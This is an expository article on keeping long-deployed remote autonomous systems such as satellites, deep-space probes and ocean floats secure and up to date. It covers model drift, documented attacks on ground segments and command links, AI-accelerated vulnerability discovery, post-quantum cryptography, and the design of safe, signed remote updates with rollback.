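# Managing software security and model drift in autonomous systems deployed for years without physical access

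## Machines that must run for years out of reach

Some autonomous systems work for years in places where nobody can repair them by hand. Satellites and deep-space probes are familiar examples, and others include Mars rovers, instruments that drift in the deep ocean, and unstaffed stations on polar ice or the seabed. Much remote equipment, however, only follows a script. In *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems*, Sheh, Geappen and Harriss call a system autonomous only if it makes decisions from its own sensing and computation. They call it automation when a machine executes predefined instructions and can depart from them only in simple ways, such as stopping at an obstacle.

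After such a machine is launched, people find security flaws in its software that nobody knew about. Its learned models, which engineers trained on example data instead of writing by hand, can also lose accuracy as the sensors wear and the surroundings change, a gradual decline known as model drift. On an office computer, the routine fix for both problems is to install a new version and, if that goes wrong, have someone restart the machine. A machine out of reach has to receive its updates over a radio link, and an attacker who gains control of that link can change the machine too.

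### Where they are and how long they last

Proba-1, a European satellite of less than a cubic metre, went into orbit on 22 October 2001. The European Space Agency (ESA) planned for it to last one or two years (the agency's pages differ), but ESA's *Proba-1's T plus 23 years in orbit* (2024) reports that it was still working in October 2024. From the start, it performed many guidance and navigation tasks without help from the ground, using commercial off-the-shelf parts. Its imaging service ended in December 2022, but ESA's *PROBA-1* page lists the satellite as active, now used to test algorithms and telecommands (commands sent by radio). Spacecraft commonly outlast their planned missions. Foust (2026), in *Light-day journey*, notes that NASA's two working Mars orbiters are each more than 20 years old, and that the agency was only then shutting down Terra, an Earth-observing satellite launched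 in 1999 for a six-year mission.

Voyager 1 is the extreme case in deep space. NASA launched it in September 1977, and on 18 November 2026 it reached one light-day from Earth, about 25.9 billion kilometres. *Voyager 1 reaches one light-day from Earth* (Boucher, 2026) reports that NASA could confirm the crossing only a day later, because the probe's signal took that long to arrive. The signal carried no data because of a fault. NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) dates the fault's discovery to 14 November, and *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that engineers were still diagnosing it as of 27 November. After a similar fault began in November 2023, engineers needed until June 2024 to restore normal operations from the ground.

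Ocean floats have shorter lives than spacecraft and are far more numerous. Argo is an international array of about 4,000 floats that measure temperature and salinity. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *ARGO* (2026) describes a ten-day cycle in which each float reports by satellite from the surface, sinks to 1,000 metres and drifts there for about nine days. Euro-Argo, the European arm of the programme, puts the battery's life at about five years, and its *Technological innovations* adds that crews retrieve almost none of the floats. The array receives some 800 new floats a year, enough to replace all 4,000 in about five years. If engineers find a flaw in the software, they can therefore at least correct it in the next year's floats, an option that the owner of a single spacecraft lacks.

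Argo's polar extension is still a pilot programme, and Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution describes its US funding as uncertain. Sea ice can also keep polar floats from surfacing to transmit. Equipment on the seabed has no direct radio link because radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so it needs a cable, an acoustic link, or a buoy or ship overhead. Most of the published evidence comes from spacecraft and may not hold for equipment under ice.

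### What such a machine consists of

An Argo float is a convenient example because it has few parts: sensors that measure the water, a small computer, a hydraulic system that makes it rise and sink, a battery, and an antenna. A spacecraft has more expensive versions of the same kinds of parts. Its sensors include cameras, thermometers, and instruments that find the Sun and stars. The onboard computer runs control software, which reads the sensors and drives the thrusters, heaters, wheels or pumps. On some newer machines, the computer also runs one or more learned models, for instance to sort images or spot odd readings.

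The ground segment comprises the stations, networks and computers on Earth that command a remote system and receive its data. Transmission to the machine is called the uplink, and transmission from it is called the downlink. Much of the downlink is telemetry, which consists of compact records of the machine's state and outputs, such as temperatures, voltages and error counts. When the control software detects a serious fault, many spacecraft switch to safe mode, a minimal state in which the machine keeps its power and radio working and waits for commands.

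### Learned models: weights, labels, training and inference

A learned model is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it. Those numbers are its weights. Take a model that decides whether a satellite photograph shows cloud. Write x for the photograph, w for the weights and f(x, w) for the model's answer. Before launch, people collect n photographs and mark each one "cloud" or "clear"; each mark is a label, the correct answer y for that photograph. Training is the search for weights that make the average error on these examples small:

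(1/n) × [L(f(x₁, w), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ, w), yₙ)]

Here L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets further from the label. A training program starts from arbitrary weights, calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the average loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Inference means using the finished model to compute an answer for a new photograph, with the weights fixed. One inference takes far less computation than training, so operators usually train the model on Earth and run only inference on the machine. The trained model is stored on board as a file of numbers, which operators can replace over the uplink like any other file.

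Some models learn without labels, through reinforcement learning. A program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a score for the results. Training then shifts the model's weights towards actions that score well. Engineers often use this method for control because they can check whether a satellite ended up pointing the right way even when they can't specify the correct movement for every instant.

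Sheh and colleagues use the task of catching a ball to show a drawback of software that learns from examples. A program written from the laws of motion contains an explicit term for gravity. A deep-learning system (one built on a neural network with many layers of weights) instead learns where balls land by watching many throws, with the advantage that its examples already include wind and air resistance. If both were moved to Mars, an engineer could change the gravity term in the first program, but the second system would have to learn again, and nobody could point to the weights that encode Earth's gravity or be sure that retraining had removed every trace of it. A machine deployed for ten years can face the same problem because its surroundings and sensors change. NASA switched off two of Voyager 1's instruments because their performance had degraded, the first of them in 1980, less than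 three years after launch.

### Delay, contact, power and old processors

The first limit is distance, which delays every command and reply. The Moon is on average 238,855 miles away and radio travels at about 186,000 miles a second, so a command and its acknowledgement take about 2.6 seconds. For Mars the round trip takes 8 to 48 minutes, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. In *Self-Organizing Resilience for Long-Term Threat Adaptation in Neuromorphic Space Systems*, Kaczmarek gives these figures and concludes that the Mars delay rules out interactive debugging, in which an engineer tries something, sees the result and tries again. For Voyager 1 the round trip takes 48 hours, and its project manager, Suzanne Dodd, told reporters that "it takes two days to diagnose anything," in remarks quoted by Foust.

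Even a nearby machine is out of contact much of the time. A satellite in low orbit can reach a ground station only while it is above that station's horizon. A float that uses the Iridium satellite service spends about 20 minutes at the surface in each ten-day cycle. Iridium carries messages both ways, which Argo's *Data transmission systems* gives as one reason for choosing it. The shrinking minority of floats on the older Argos service must stay at the surface for 6 to 12 hours to ensure their data get through. On land and at sea, the obstacle may be something other than distance. *Challenges and Progress in Predictive Maintenance of Long-Endurance & Long-Range Uncrewed Platforms* (Lu, Cvijic and Balasuriya, 2024) lists bad conditions, rules against transmitting in ecologically sensitive areas, jamming by an adversary, and an operator's wish to stay hidden.

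Ground antennas also limit contact with spacecraft in deep space. According to NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the agency's Deep Space Network has 14 working antennas at three sites. OIG's 2023 audit found that missions at times asked for 40% more antenna time than the network could supply. Only one antenna, in Canberra, can send commands to the Voyagers. Space Daily's *Voyager 1's signal now takes more than 23 hours to reach Earth* reports that NASA took it out of service for upgrades from May 2025 to February 2026, except for brief periods in August and December. For most of those nine months, nobody could have sent either probe a correction. Voyager 1 transmits only 160 bits per second, according to NDTV's *New Year, New Milestone* (2026), so sending one megabyte takes almost 14 hours.

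Power limits what a machine can do between contacts. Voyager 1 runs on heat from decaying plutonium and loses about 4 watts a year, according to Universe Magazine's *Battling for every watt*. Scientific American's *NASA shuts down one of Voyager 1's instruments* reports that the spacecraft's power dropped unexpectedly during a manoeuvre in late February 2026, and that engineers switched off another instrument in April. They followed an order of shutdowns that the science and engineering teams had agreed on years earlier, according to JPL's *NASA Shuts Off Instrument on Voyager 1 to Keep Spacecraft Operating* (2026). The table on NASA's *Mission Status* page lists two of the spacecraft's ten instruments as still running.

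These machines keep their original onboard computers. Voyager 1 runs on hardware from the 1970s, and Proba-1 on parts chosen before its launch in October 2001. Any new software or model has to fit the old processor and memory.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

A failure among ordinary office computers gives some idea of how much physical access matters. The security company CrowdStrike supplies a program that monitors Windows computers for signs of attack, and updates it by sending out small files of pattern-matching rules. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services.

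CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between one type of rule, which had 21 fields, and the program on each computer, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed for months because every test and every earlier file had a wildcard in the last field, which accepts anything, so the program never looked for the missing value. A rule in the new file needed that value, so the program read invalid memory past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the file because it assumed the program would supply 21 values. The company also did not release the file in stages, which might have limited the damage to a small first group.

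The file contained rules, which CrowdStrike classes as configuration data, and no program code. New model weights are data in the same sense. Files of either kind can still cause harm if the software that reads them has a flaw.

CrowdStrike's program loads early in the start-up of Windows, so restarting a machine did not reliably fix it. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* describes the remedy, which was to start each computer in Windows' safe mode and delete the file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reports that someone had to do this separately on every machine unless the organisation's administrators could automate it. The work was tedious, but by 29 July about 99% of the Windows installations were back online. A satellite operator cannot send anyone to the machine. If an update stops a spacecraft from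 starting or receiving radio signals, the only remedies are those its engineers built in before launch. A spacecraft's safe mode therefore has to start by itself.

### How much a learned model now controls

For most of their history in space, learned models have processed data, where a mistake means losing an image or a measurement. Mistakes in controlling a satellite's orientation are more serious. A satellite has to keep its solar panels facing the Sun and its antenna facing Earth, and if it points the wrong way, it may lose the link operators would use to correct it.

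Engineers have handed over this control gradually. Whitney and Melville (2025), in *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe a learned agent for a CubeSat, a small satellite built from 10-centimetre cubes. The agent reads a summary of live telemetry and selects high-level commands, which conventional software then executes. An earlier project on ESA's OPS-SAT satellite worked at a lower level of control. It attempted to let a learned agent adjust the output of a conventional controller, which would still do most of the steering. *LeLaR* (2025), which recounts that attempt, presents its own flight as the first demonstration in orbit of an AI-based controller for attitude, or orientation.

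*AFRL demonstrates neural network control of satellite bus in orbit*, a US Air Force Research Laboratory press release of 28 July 2026, reports that the laboratory trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, tested it in simulation and on the ground, and then uplinked it to a CubeSat already in orbit. Within a single orbit and without human intervention, the network turned the satellite to its objective while avoiding hazardous conditions. The satellite also carried a "watchdog", which detects situations outside those that engineers have verified so that a backup can take over, and "guardrails", which step in when the satellite nears a preset safety limit. Both ran in shadow mode, calculating how they would respond without acting, so neither could override the network on this flight. The release does not give the pointing error or how often the two systems would have intervened. The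 flight shows that a network can steer a satellite for a short time, but not whether it would still steer well after five years of sensor wear.

### One channel for repair and for attack

If such a network drifts, or someone finds a flaw in the software around it, the operators need to send new weights or new code. These updates can extend even to steering, since the network that took over the steering in the laboratory's flight had arrived by uplink. An intruder who could send commands, or who had broken into the ground computers that prepare them, could use the same route to install their own network. Sheh and colleagues argue that greater connectivity and automation raise cybersecurity risk and AI risk together. Their examples are mostly drones for police and rescue work, though they expect the principles to apply to vehicles on land and water.

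Blocking all changes after launch would remove much of this exposure, but it would also leave every flaw in place. Kaczmarek claims that on a mission of several years, an attack detector trained before launch "will inevitably become obsolete". He did not measure this, and the speed of the decline surely varies from task to task. The oldest Argo floats come close to blocking all changes because their satellite link only transmits, so nobody can use it to send them a malicious command or a correction.

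## How attackers can reach a remote system, and why the risk grows with age

Besides the uplink, an attacker can exploit a weakness in the ground computers, the radio equipment or the software on the machine, which come from many different companies. Spacecraft engineers can check their designs against *Space Attack Research & Tactic Analysis (SPARTA)*, a public catalogue of attacks from the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the US government. SPARTA arranges 87 techniques in nine columns that follow the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance, through gaining access and moving between components, to the final damage. The corporation introduced it in October 2022 and has since extended it from spacecraft to the ground segment. New Space Economy dates version 3.2 to 11 March 2026.

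Few attacks on spacecraft are well documented, so SPARTA also includes techniques that researchers have tried only in a laboratory, according to SC Magazine's *New framework outlines potential threats to space systems*. An entry in the catalogue means that an attack is plausible, even if it has never happened to a real mission.

### The ground segment

The ground segment's computers already have the keys, the command software and a working antenna. Without breaking any encryption, someone who controls them can send commands that the machine accepts as genuine. Many of these computers also connect to office networks, so ordinary attacks work on them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not Just Spies and Saboteurs* reports that an analyst at Space ISAC, the space industry's threat-sharing group, told a June meeting that even the more sophisticated campaigns it had identified over the past year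 began with phishing. Phishing messages trick staff into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. Criminals also use this route for money. Mayer Brown's *Securing the Final Frontier* (2025) cites Space ISAC's count of roughly 25 space organisations targeted by ransomware groups in 2024. In March 2025, Poland's space agency had to disconnect its network from the internet to contain a breach, according to the World Economic Forum's *Securing space tech* (2025).

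The best-documented case is the attack on KA-SAT, a satellite network that supplies home broadband in Europe, on 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attacker got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff reach an internal network from outside. The attacker then moved through the management network to the part that controls customers' equipment, and sent legitimate management commands to many home modems at once. The commands overwrote key data in the modems' memory, and tens of thousands of modems went offline.

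Aerospace America compared Viasat's account with two outside investigations and found that all three agree on the VPN's role. Mayer Brown, unlike Viasat, attributes the damage to malware that wiped the modems. Both may be right, since commands can also deliver malware, but Viasat reported no tampering with the modems' own software. Viasat also found no evidence that the attacker had compromised the satellite.

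Viasat says a factory reset could fully restore each modem, but it had shipped nearly 30,000 new ones to distributors by the end of March because replacement was the quickest fix where an over-the-air update was not enough. Replacement worked only because the modems were in people's homes. A stronger check on the source of the commands would not have helped, because they came from the operator's own management network.

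Operators can block this route inside the ground segment by restricting each account to the commands its holder needs and checking every request, even those from inside the network. Experts at a June 2026 webinar recommended both measures, according to Via Satellite's *Space Sector Faces 400% Surge in Cyberattacks Amid Iran War, Experts Say*. Neither protects against physical force. On 9 March 2026, a Hezbollah missile destroyed ground stations in Israel belonging to the satellite operator SES, according to Via Satellite's *The Space Sector Under Cyber Fire in the US-Israel-Iran War* (2026). An operator that rents antennas from a shared global network can switch to another site, but then depends on the company that owns the network.

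### The radio link

Attackers with their own transmitter can bypass the operator's ground segment. Willbold, Schloegel, Vögele and colleagues (2023), in *Space Odyssey*, put the price of a working ground station below $10,000, though satellite builders long assumed that few people could afford one. They also note that cloud companies now rent out antenna time. What an attacker gains depends on whether the machine checks who sent a command.

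To find out how real satellites handle this, the team spent a long time persuading developers to share firmware, the software built into a device. The team obtained firmware for three satellites and found 13 vulnerabilities.

| Satellite | Protection of the command link | Most serious result | How the team tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESTCube-1, an Estonian CubeSat retired in 2015 | None | Full control of the satellite | On a partial copy built in the laboratory |
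| OPS-SAT, an ESA CubeSat launched in 2019 | None on one radio, encryption on the other | Full control of the satellite | In a software emulator |
| Flying Laptop, a University of Stuttgart satellite launched in 2017 | Encryption without authentication | Running any code, for someone who first gets past the encryption | By reading the code only |

On the copy of ESTCube-1, the researchers sent commands through the radio interface and made the satellite's unmodified software play a sound through a loudspeaker. They had connected the loudspeaker in place of the satellite's propulsion experiment to show that an intruder could operate the hardware. OPS-SAT's communication software offered encryption and authentication, but its builders had switched both off for one radio. Flying Laptop's encryption hides a command's contents but doesn't prove who sent it, so an attacker might still record a genuine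 command and resend it later.

Willbold and colleagues also surveyed 19 satellite professionals, who described 17 satellites. Nine of the satellites had some measure to stop outsiders from taking control and three had none; for the other five, the respondents did not know or would not say. Five respondents said the measure was encryption, and five said it was an obscure protocol, meaning that outsiders were not supposed to know how the satellite's messages worked. The researchers conclude that most small satellites outside the big constellations do not protect their commands. That follows only if obscurity counts as no protection and the satellites relying on it had nothing better. The sample was also small and entirely European. The survey is good evidence that unprotected satellites are common, but it is not enough to show that they are the majority.

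Machines at sea often depend on radio links run by other organisations. Most Argo floats report through Iridium, which has been in service since 1998. *Cybersecurity analysis of the Iridium satellite network* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a study by European academics which found that Iridium's voice, messaging and data services are unencrypted, and that attackers can clone its SIM cards and jam the service. An attacker with a cloned card might be able to change a float's settings, depending on the checks in the float's own software, which the study did not examine.

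Authenticating commands on board blocks most attacks over the radio, though not jamming. But a spacecraft in safe mode may accept commands through a backup receiver with fewer checks, so that its operators can recover it after a fault. SPARTA has an entry for attacks that exploit this.

### Software and parts from suppliers

A flaw in a supplier's product is on the machine before launch, and every other customer who uses that product has it too. OPS-SAT's software included a small file-storage library from the makers of its onboard computer. Willbold and colleagues found an error in it that could let an attacker run any code. OPS-SAT was safe from this error because no radio command reached the faulty function. The same library is on roughly 75 other spacecraft, and any that let operators rename files by radio are probably vulnerable.

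Researchers have continued to find such flaws. In August 2025, Milenko Starcik and Andrzej Olchawa of the German company VisionSpace presented vulnerabilities in two open-source mission control programs, Yamcs and OpenC3 COSMOS, and in NASA's core Flight System, which runs on spacecraft. In a simulation, they made a satellite fire its thrusters without the change immediately appearing on the controller's screen. CYSAT, a satellite security conference series that also publishes news, reported in late 2026 that a single flaw in one satellite radio put 28 missions at risk. It also reported that a CubeSpace reaction wheel, which spins to turn a satellite, checked new firmware before installing it but did not use a digital signature to do so. Simpler checks can catch a file damaged in transmission, but a signature also shows who produced it.

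An attacker can also get in through a supplier whose product has no flaws. Kratos, a satellite technology company, describes a North Korean campaign that sends software developers fake job offers with malicious coding assignments. It also describes a ransomware group that broke into a technology supplier and exposed sensitive aerospace and defence data. Buyers can defend themselves by keeping an inventory of every component and testing what they receive, but many do neither thoroughly. The US Government Accountability Office found in November 2026 that the Pentagon lacks a coordinated view of supply-chain risks to military space systems, according to SatNews' *GAO Finds Pentagon Lacks Coordinated View of Military Space Supply Chain Risks* (2026). In the survey by Willbold and colleagues, only two respondents reported penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in. None reported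 fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed input to see whether it fails.

### Movement between components

Engineers usually divide a satellite into a payload, such as a camera, and a bus, which supplies power, steering and communications. The connection between the two matters a great deal because an intruder in the payload can steal or falsify its data, but one who crosses into the bus controls the satellite.

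ESA built the OPS-SAT satellite to run outsiders' experiments, which made it an unusually good test of the connection between the payload computer and the bus. Each experiment ran in an isolated area of the payload computer. In 2021 the researcher Didelot found a way to get from that area into the rest of the computer, and ESA fixed the flaws. Willbold and colleagues then found that the bus handled commands from the payload computer the same way as commands from the ground. Anyone who controlled the payload computer could therefore have replaced the bus's software.

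In April 2023, a team from the French company Thales attacked the satellite in orbit, with ESA's permission, and presented the results at a conference in Paris. Starting with the ordinary access that any experimenter had, the team exploited several vulnerabilities to install their own code. This let them alter pictures from the onboard camera and mask chosen areas on the ground while hiding what they had done. ESA could restore normal operation throughout. The exercise showed that an intruder could falsify a working satellite's data, but it did not demonstrate a hostile takeover of the bus, which Willbold and colleagues had shown only in an emulator.

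Separating the payload from the bus blocks this kind of movement. Willbold and colleagues found no link between the two on Flying Laptop. Full separation is a drawback for a machine that runs learned models, because a model in the payload needs some connection to the bus to steer or save power. Designers can still limit that connection to a few harmless commands that the bus can reverse.

### How the attacks were counted

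The 400% in Via Satellite's headline comes from Norm Laudermilch, security chief of the satellite-imagery company Vantor. He told the June 2026 webinar that "we're operating at a tempo about 400% above where we were before the war" with Iran. He didn't say how many attacks there were or what he counted as an attack, and "we" may refer only to Vantor.

Clémence Poirier of the Swiss university ETH Zurich reports a larger count in *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025* (2026), which found 407 operations that year by searching hundreds of Telegram channels, criminal forums and other open sources. This method picks up attacks that somebody publicised, and attackers exaggerate. An earlier ETH Zurich study, reported by The Jerusalem Post, counted 237 operations from October 2023, but it included only those connected with the war between Israel and Hamas, so the two counts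 can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

Poirier's count of operations fell between two similar conflicts, from more than 67 linked to the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 to at least 25 in the first two months of the war that began in February 2026. In her Via Satellite article, she calls the second figure a likely undercount because police had closed some of the forums where criminals advertise stolen data. She judged that the later attacks were fewer overall but more sophisticated, and that they included retaliation by states and groups linked to them. Some attacks stay secret for years. Ukrainian hackers admitted only in August 2025 that they were behind a 2023 attack on the Russian satellite operator Dozor-Teleport, according to Via Satellite's *10 Defining Moments in Cybersecurity and Space in 2025*.

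These figures don't establish how fast attacks are rising, but they consistently point to attackers getting in through systems on the ground. Maldonado (2026), in *407 ciberataques al sector espacial, ninguno contra un satélite*, reports that none of the 407 operations touched a satellite in orbit, and the 2026 attacks that Poirier identified all entered through ground systems or office networks. She also cautions that few satellites can detect an intrusion, so attacks on board may have gone unnoticed.

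### What changes as a system ages

A machine can become less secure even if its software stays the same, because people find and publish flaws in its components while those flaws become harder to fix. The file-storage library on OPS-SAT was last updated in 2014, five years before the satellite's launch, and Willbold and colleagues think its maintainers will probably never fix it. Mission engineers can write their own fix, but they need hardware to test it on. When the researchers looked for a copy of OPS-SAT's computer board, similar boards were already out of production.

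A secret key that never changes also becomes less safe with age, because it passes through more hands, backups and contractors' computers every year, and a single leak compromises it. If the builders stored the key in memory that nobody can rewrite, the operator cannot replace it after a theft. Other protections are built into hardware, such as the dedicated circuit board that decrypts commands on the satellite Flying Laptop. Its builders planned to add authentication only in the satellite's successor.

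An old weakness can remain after the owner replaces the hardware, because the new hardware has to work with older equipment. Iridium launched a full new generation of satellites between 2017 and 2019, but they had to serve existing handsets and modems, so much of the 1990s radio design remained in use.

The loss of experienced staff is harder to measure. Willbold and colleagues found that satellite software is often custom-made and poorly documented, which slowed their analysis considerably. Engineers who inherit a ten-year-old mission face the same difficulty. They may not know why a predecessor left a protection switched off, or what will stop working if they turn it on.

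### Quantum computers and new weaknesses in cryptography

A satellite launched now with a planned life of 15 years will fly until 2041, and its cryptography has to stay secure that long. Much of the risk is in public-key cryptography, in which the operator signs a file with a private key and the machine checks it with a matching public one. To forge a signature, an attacker would have to solve a mathematical problem, such as factoring a very large number, that a large enough quantum computer could solve but ordinary computers can't in any useful time. Ciphers in which both sides share one secret key are much less exposed, provided the key is long.

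In August 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three standards for algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. In a draft plan that November, it proposed to disallow the older public-key algorithms after 2035, when the satellite in this example would still have six years left in its mission.

The newer algorithms need more memory and longer messages. A signature with Ed25519, a common older scheme, takes 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of the new standards, takes 2,420. The ESTCube-1 team gave 9,600 bits per second as a typical radio speed for a satellite of that kind. At that speed, the old signature takes about 0.05 seconds to send and the new one about 2 seconds. That delay hardly matters for a software update that takes days to upload, but it would greatly slow every short command. A designer might therefore use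 the new signatures for updates and a shared secret key for commands. On a machine already in orbit, the old processor may not have enough memory for the new code.

Cryptographic weaknesses can also appear without a quantum computer. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies addressed weaknesses that they had found and reported to the US government. They say these pose no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. That is limited comfort to a satellite operator, whose equipment has to stay secure for 15 years. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether the findings affect an algorithm they use. The safest course is to launch with algorithms and keys that the operator can replace later.

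### How many flaws are open at once

A simple formula from the study of queues, Little's law, shows how discovery and repair together determine a system's exposure:

average number of open flaws = flaws discovered per year × average wait for a patch, in years

Suppose that people discover twelve relevant flaws a year in a satellite's software, and that each waits six months for a patch. On average, 12 × 0.5 = 6 known flaws are unpatched at any time. This average holds however irregularly the discoveries arrive, as long as the discovery rate and the average wait stay stable over the long run. If the operator never patches anything, the number keeps growing and reaches 12 × 10 = 120 after ten years.

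Most missions fall between these two cases, because engineers can correct some flaws and not others. If they can patch eleven of each year's twelve flaws within six months and the last is in hardware, then after ten years about 5.5 flaws are waiting for a patch and ten are permanent. Permanent flaws eventually outnumber those waiting for a patch because they accumulate, even if only one is added each year.

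The numbers are invented. A raw count includes many flaws in functions that no attacker can reach, which overstates the danger, but it also leaves out flaws that attackers have found and kept secret.

### Faster attackers, and the defence of obscurity

AI changes both the discovery rate and the wait. If it triples the rate to 36 flaws a year and the wait remains six months, the average number of open flaws rises from 6 to 18. To get back to 6, the operator would have to cut the wait to two months. Uploading new firmware to a satellite like ESTCube-1 takes several days to a week, according to the satellite's team, and that doesn't include the testing beforehand.

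Attackers also exploit known flaws sooner. When a supplier publishes a fix, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and AI speeds up the comparison. In mid-2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that the most advanced AI models were transforming attackers' capabilities within months rather than years, according to Via Satellite. Laudermilch said at the same webinar that AI had made attacks easier to start and more complex. He now puts detecting and containing intruders ahead of patching. No one has published a measurement of how much faster attacks on spacecraft have become, so the claim that they have sped up rests on the judgement of people in the field.

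Defenders have the same tools. SecurityWeek's *AI-Assisted Tool Helped Secure Satellite Communication System After 2022 Russian Hacking* (2026) reports the use of a product from the company Atalanta to test the resilience of Viasat's network. Poirier told the webinar that AI is good at finding flaws to patch, but that nobody can patch everything on a satellite, so operators should start with the flaws attackers are most likely to use. Finding flaws faster also speeds up repairs less on a satellite than on an office network, because testing and the radio link still limit how quickly operators can patch.

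Some operators reply that old systems are safe because their hardware is rare and their design secret. This argument has some merit. The 17 satellites surveyed by Willbold and colleagues used eight different processor designs, and the researchers had to write an emulator from scratch for OPS-SAT because analysis tools barely supported its processor. Most attackers would choose an easier target, which is consistent with Poirier's 407 cases including no known attack on an orbiting satellite.

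But the same researchers did get through. Schloegel, one of the paper's authors, points out in Ruhr University Bochum's *Satellite security lags decades behind the state of the art* that people can learn how an undocumented system works by taking its software apart. AI that reads unfamiliar machine code makes this easier. Secret designs also leak. In March 2026 a hacker group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards published what it presented as pictures of system designs from Gulf satellite companies. Obscurity probably delays attackers, and that may be enough for a mission of a year or two. Over fifteen years it is a poor substitute for authentication, because an operator may be able to replace a stolen key but cannot make a published design secret again.

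## Updating software from a distance without losing the machine

Patching closes security flaws, but a bad patch can disable a remote machine, including the radio it needs to receive a fix. Engineers therefore keep a working copy of the old software on board and check the new version at each stage before the machine depends on it.

### One update from start to finish

Suppose that a satellite's control program takes up 2 megabytes, the uplink carries 1,000 bits per second, and each pass over the ground station lasts ten minutes. The operator's engineers have corrected a flaw in the source code and now build the program, which means translating the code into instructions for the satellite's processor. An intruder on the build computer could insert instructions that nobody reviewed, so careful teams build on two separate computers and compare the results. They also keep the build tools, because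 the supplier may no longer offer them ten years later.

The engineers then run the new program on a ground copy of the satellite's computer. Without this test, the program would run on that hardware for the first time in orbit. The copy has to match the satellite as it is now, including every past patch, changed setting and failed part.

After the test, the operators compute the program's digest, a short number that changes if any bit of the program changes, and sign the digest with a private key. Without the signature, the satellite could not tell the operators' program from an intruder's.

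Sending the whole 2-megabyte program would take 16,000 seconds of contact, or 27 passes. Most of the program is unchanged, so a tool on the ground compares the two versions and produces a patch file that lists the stretches to copy from the old version and the new bytes to insert between them. A 40-kilobyte patch takes just over five minutes to send and fits into one pass. The same method works for a model's weights. Applying a patch to the wrong old version corrupts the program, so the satellite first checks that the digest of its copy matches the digest of the version the engineers started from.

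The ground station sends the patch in numbered blocks, each with a checksum, and the satellite reports which blocks are missing. If the patch went up as one long file, a burst of noise could force the operator to send it all again. For a probe two days away by radio, the operator can also send spare blocks computed from the others, so the probe can rebuild lost blocks without requesting them again.

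Once the satellite has every block, it rebuilds the full program and compares its digest with the signed one. Without this check, it might install a program damaged by noise, a faulty patch or an attacker. The satellite should repeat the check every time it starts, because radiation can flip bits in memory.

The satellite writes the rebuilt program into an inactive slot, a second area of memory, while the old program keeps running from the first. With only one slot, a power failure halfway through writing would leave the satellite without a complete program to start from. Two slots need twice the storage, which an old computer may not have.

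The satellite then marks the new program as on trial and restarts under a watchdog timer, a separate circuit that restarts the computer unless the running program resets the timer every few seconds. If the new program freezes, the timer runs out and the computer restarts. The boot loader, a small program that runs first at every start, then finds the trial mark and starts the old version. Without a watchdog, the satellite would stay frozen because nobody is there to restart it by hand.

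A new program can also run smoothly with the radio off or the antenna turned away from Earth, so a satellite that confirmed its own updates as soon as they started could keep a program that had cut it off. The satellite should therefore keep the new version only after the operator has received its telemetry and sent a command to confirm it. If no confirmation arrives within, say, three days, the satellite rolls back to the last version known to work.

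### Who can authorise an update

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has published a general design for such updates, called SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things). *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021) describes it for devices with few resources. The design's main component is a manifest, a small signed file that describes the update. A companion IETF document lists the fields a manifest can contain, including the device type, the program's digest, a number that rises with every release and, for patches, the old version's digest.

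A manifest protects the update whatever route it takes to the device, so an operator who rents antennas can let another company transmit it. That company could delay the update but not alter it unnoticed. The same mechanism can deliver new configuration settings as well as programs.

If one key is enough to sign a manifest, whoever steals that key can install anything. Uptane, an open design for updating cars, reduces this danger by splitting the authority between two servers. One holds signed records of every genuine program, and its most important keys stay offline. The other, called the director, selects the programs for each car and must sign its instructions with online keys. A unit that performs full verification installs a program only if the director's instructions match the signed records, so an intruder who controls the director can send a car the wrong genuine program but can't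 introduce one that isn't in the records.

Small units may check only the director's records, which Uptane calls partial verification. Uptane's standard requires full verification by the car's main update units and at least partial verification by any other unit that receives updates by radio. A satellite's main computer could perform full verification, and a camera or reaction wheel could perform partial verification. But Uptane's checks mainly defend against forged updates. They don't help if the operator signs a genuine update that contains a mistake, and a satellite can't go to a garage for repair as a car can.

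### Three missions that operators lost by accident

Operators have lost at least three spacecraft after sending genuine commands that contained mistakes. In all three cases, they had changed stored settings or sequences but not the main program.

Viking Lander 1 had been on Mars for more than five years when its batteries began to weaken. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, recounts that engineers sent it a new battery-charging sequence on 19 November 1982 (11 November, according to NASA's Viking 1 page) and never heard from it again. They had written the sequence over the memory used to point the main antenna. The lander's only working receiver was connected to that antenna, so the mistake cut the uplink as well as the downlink.

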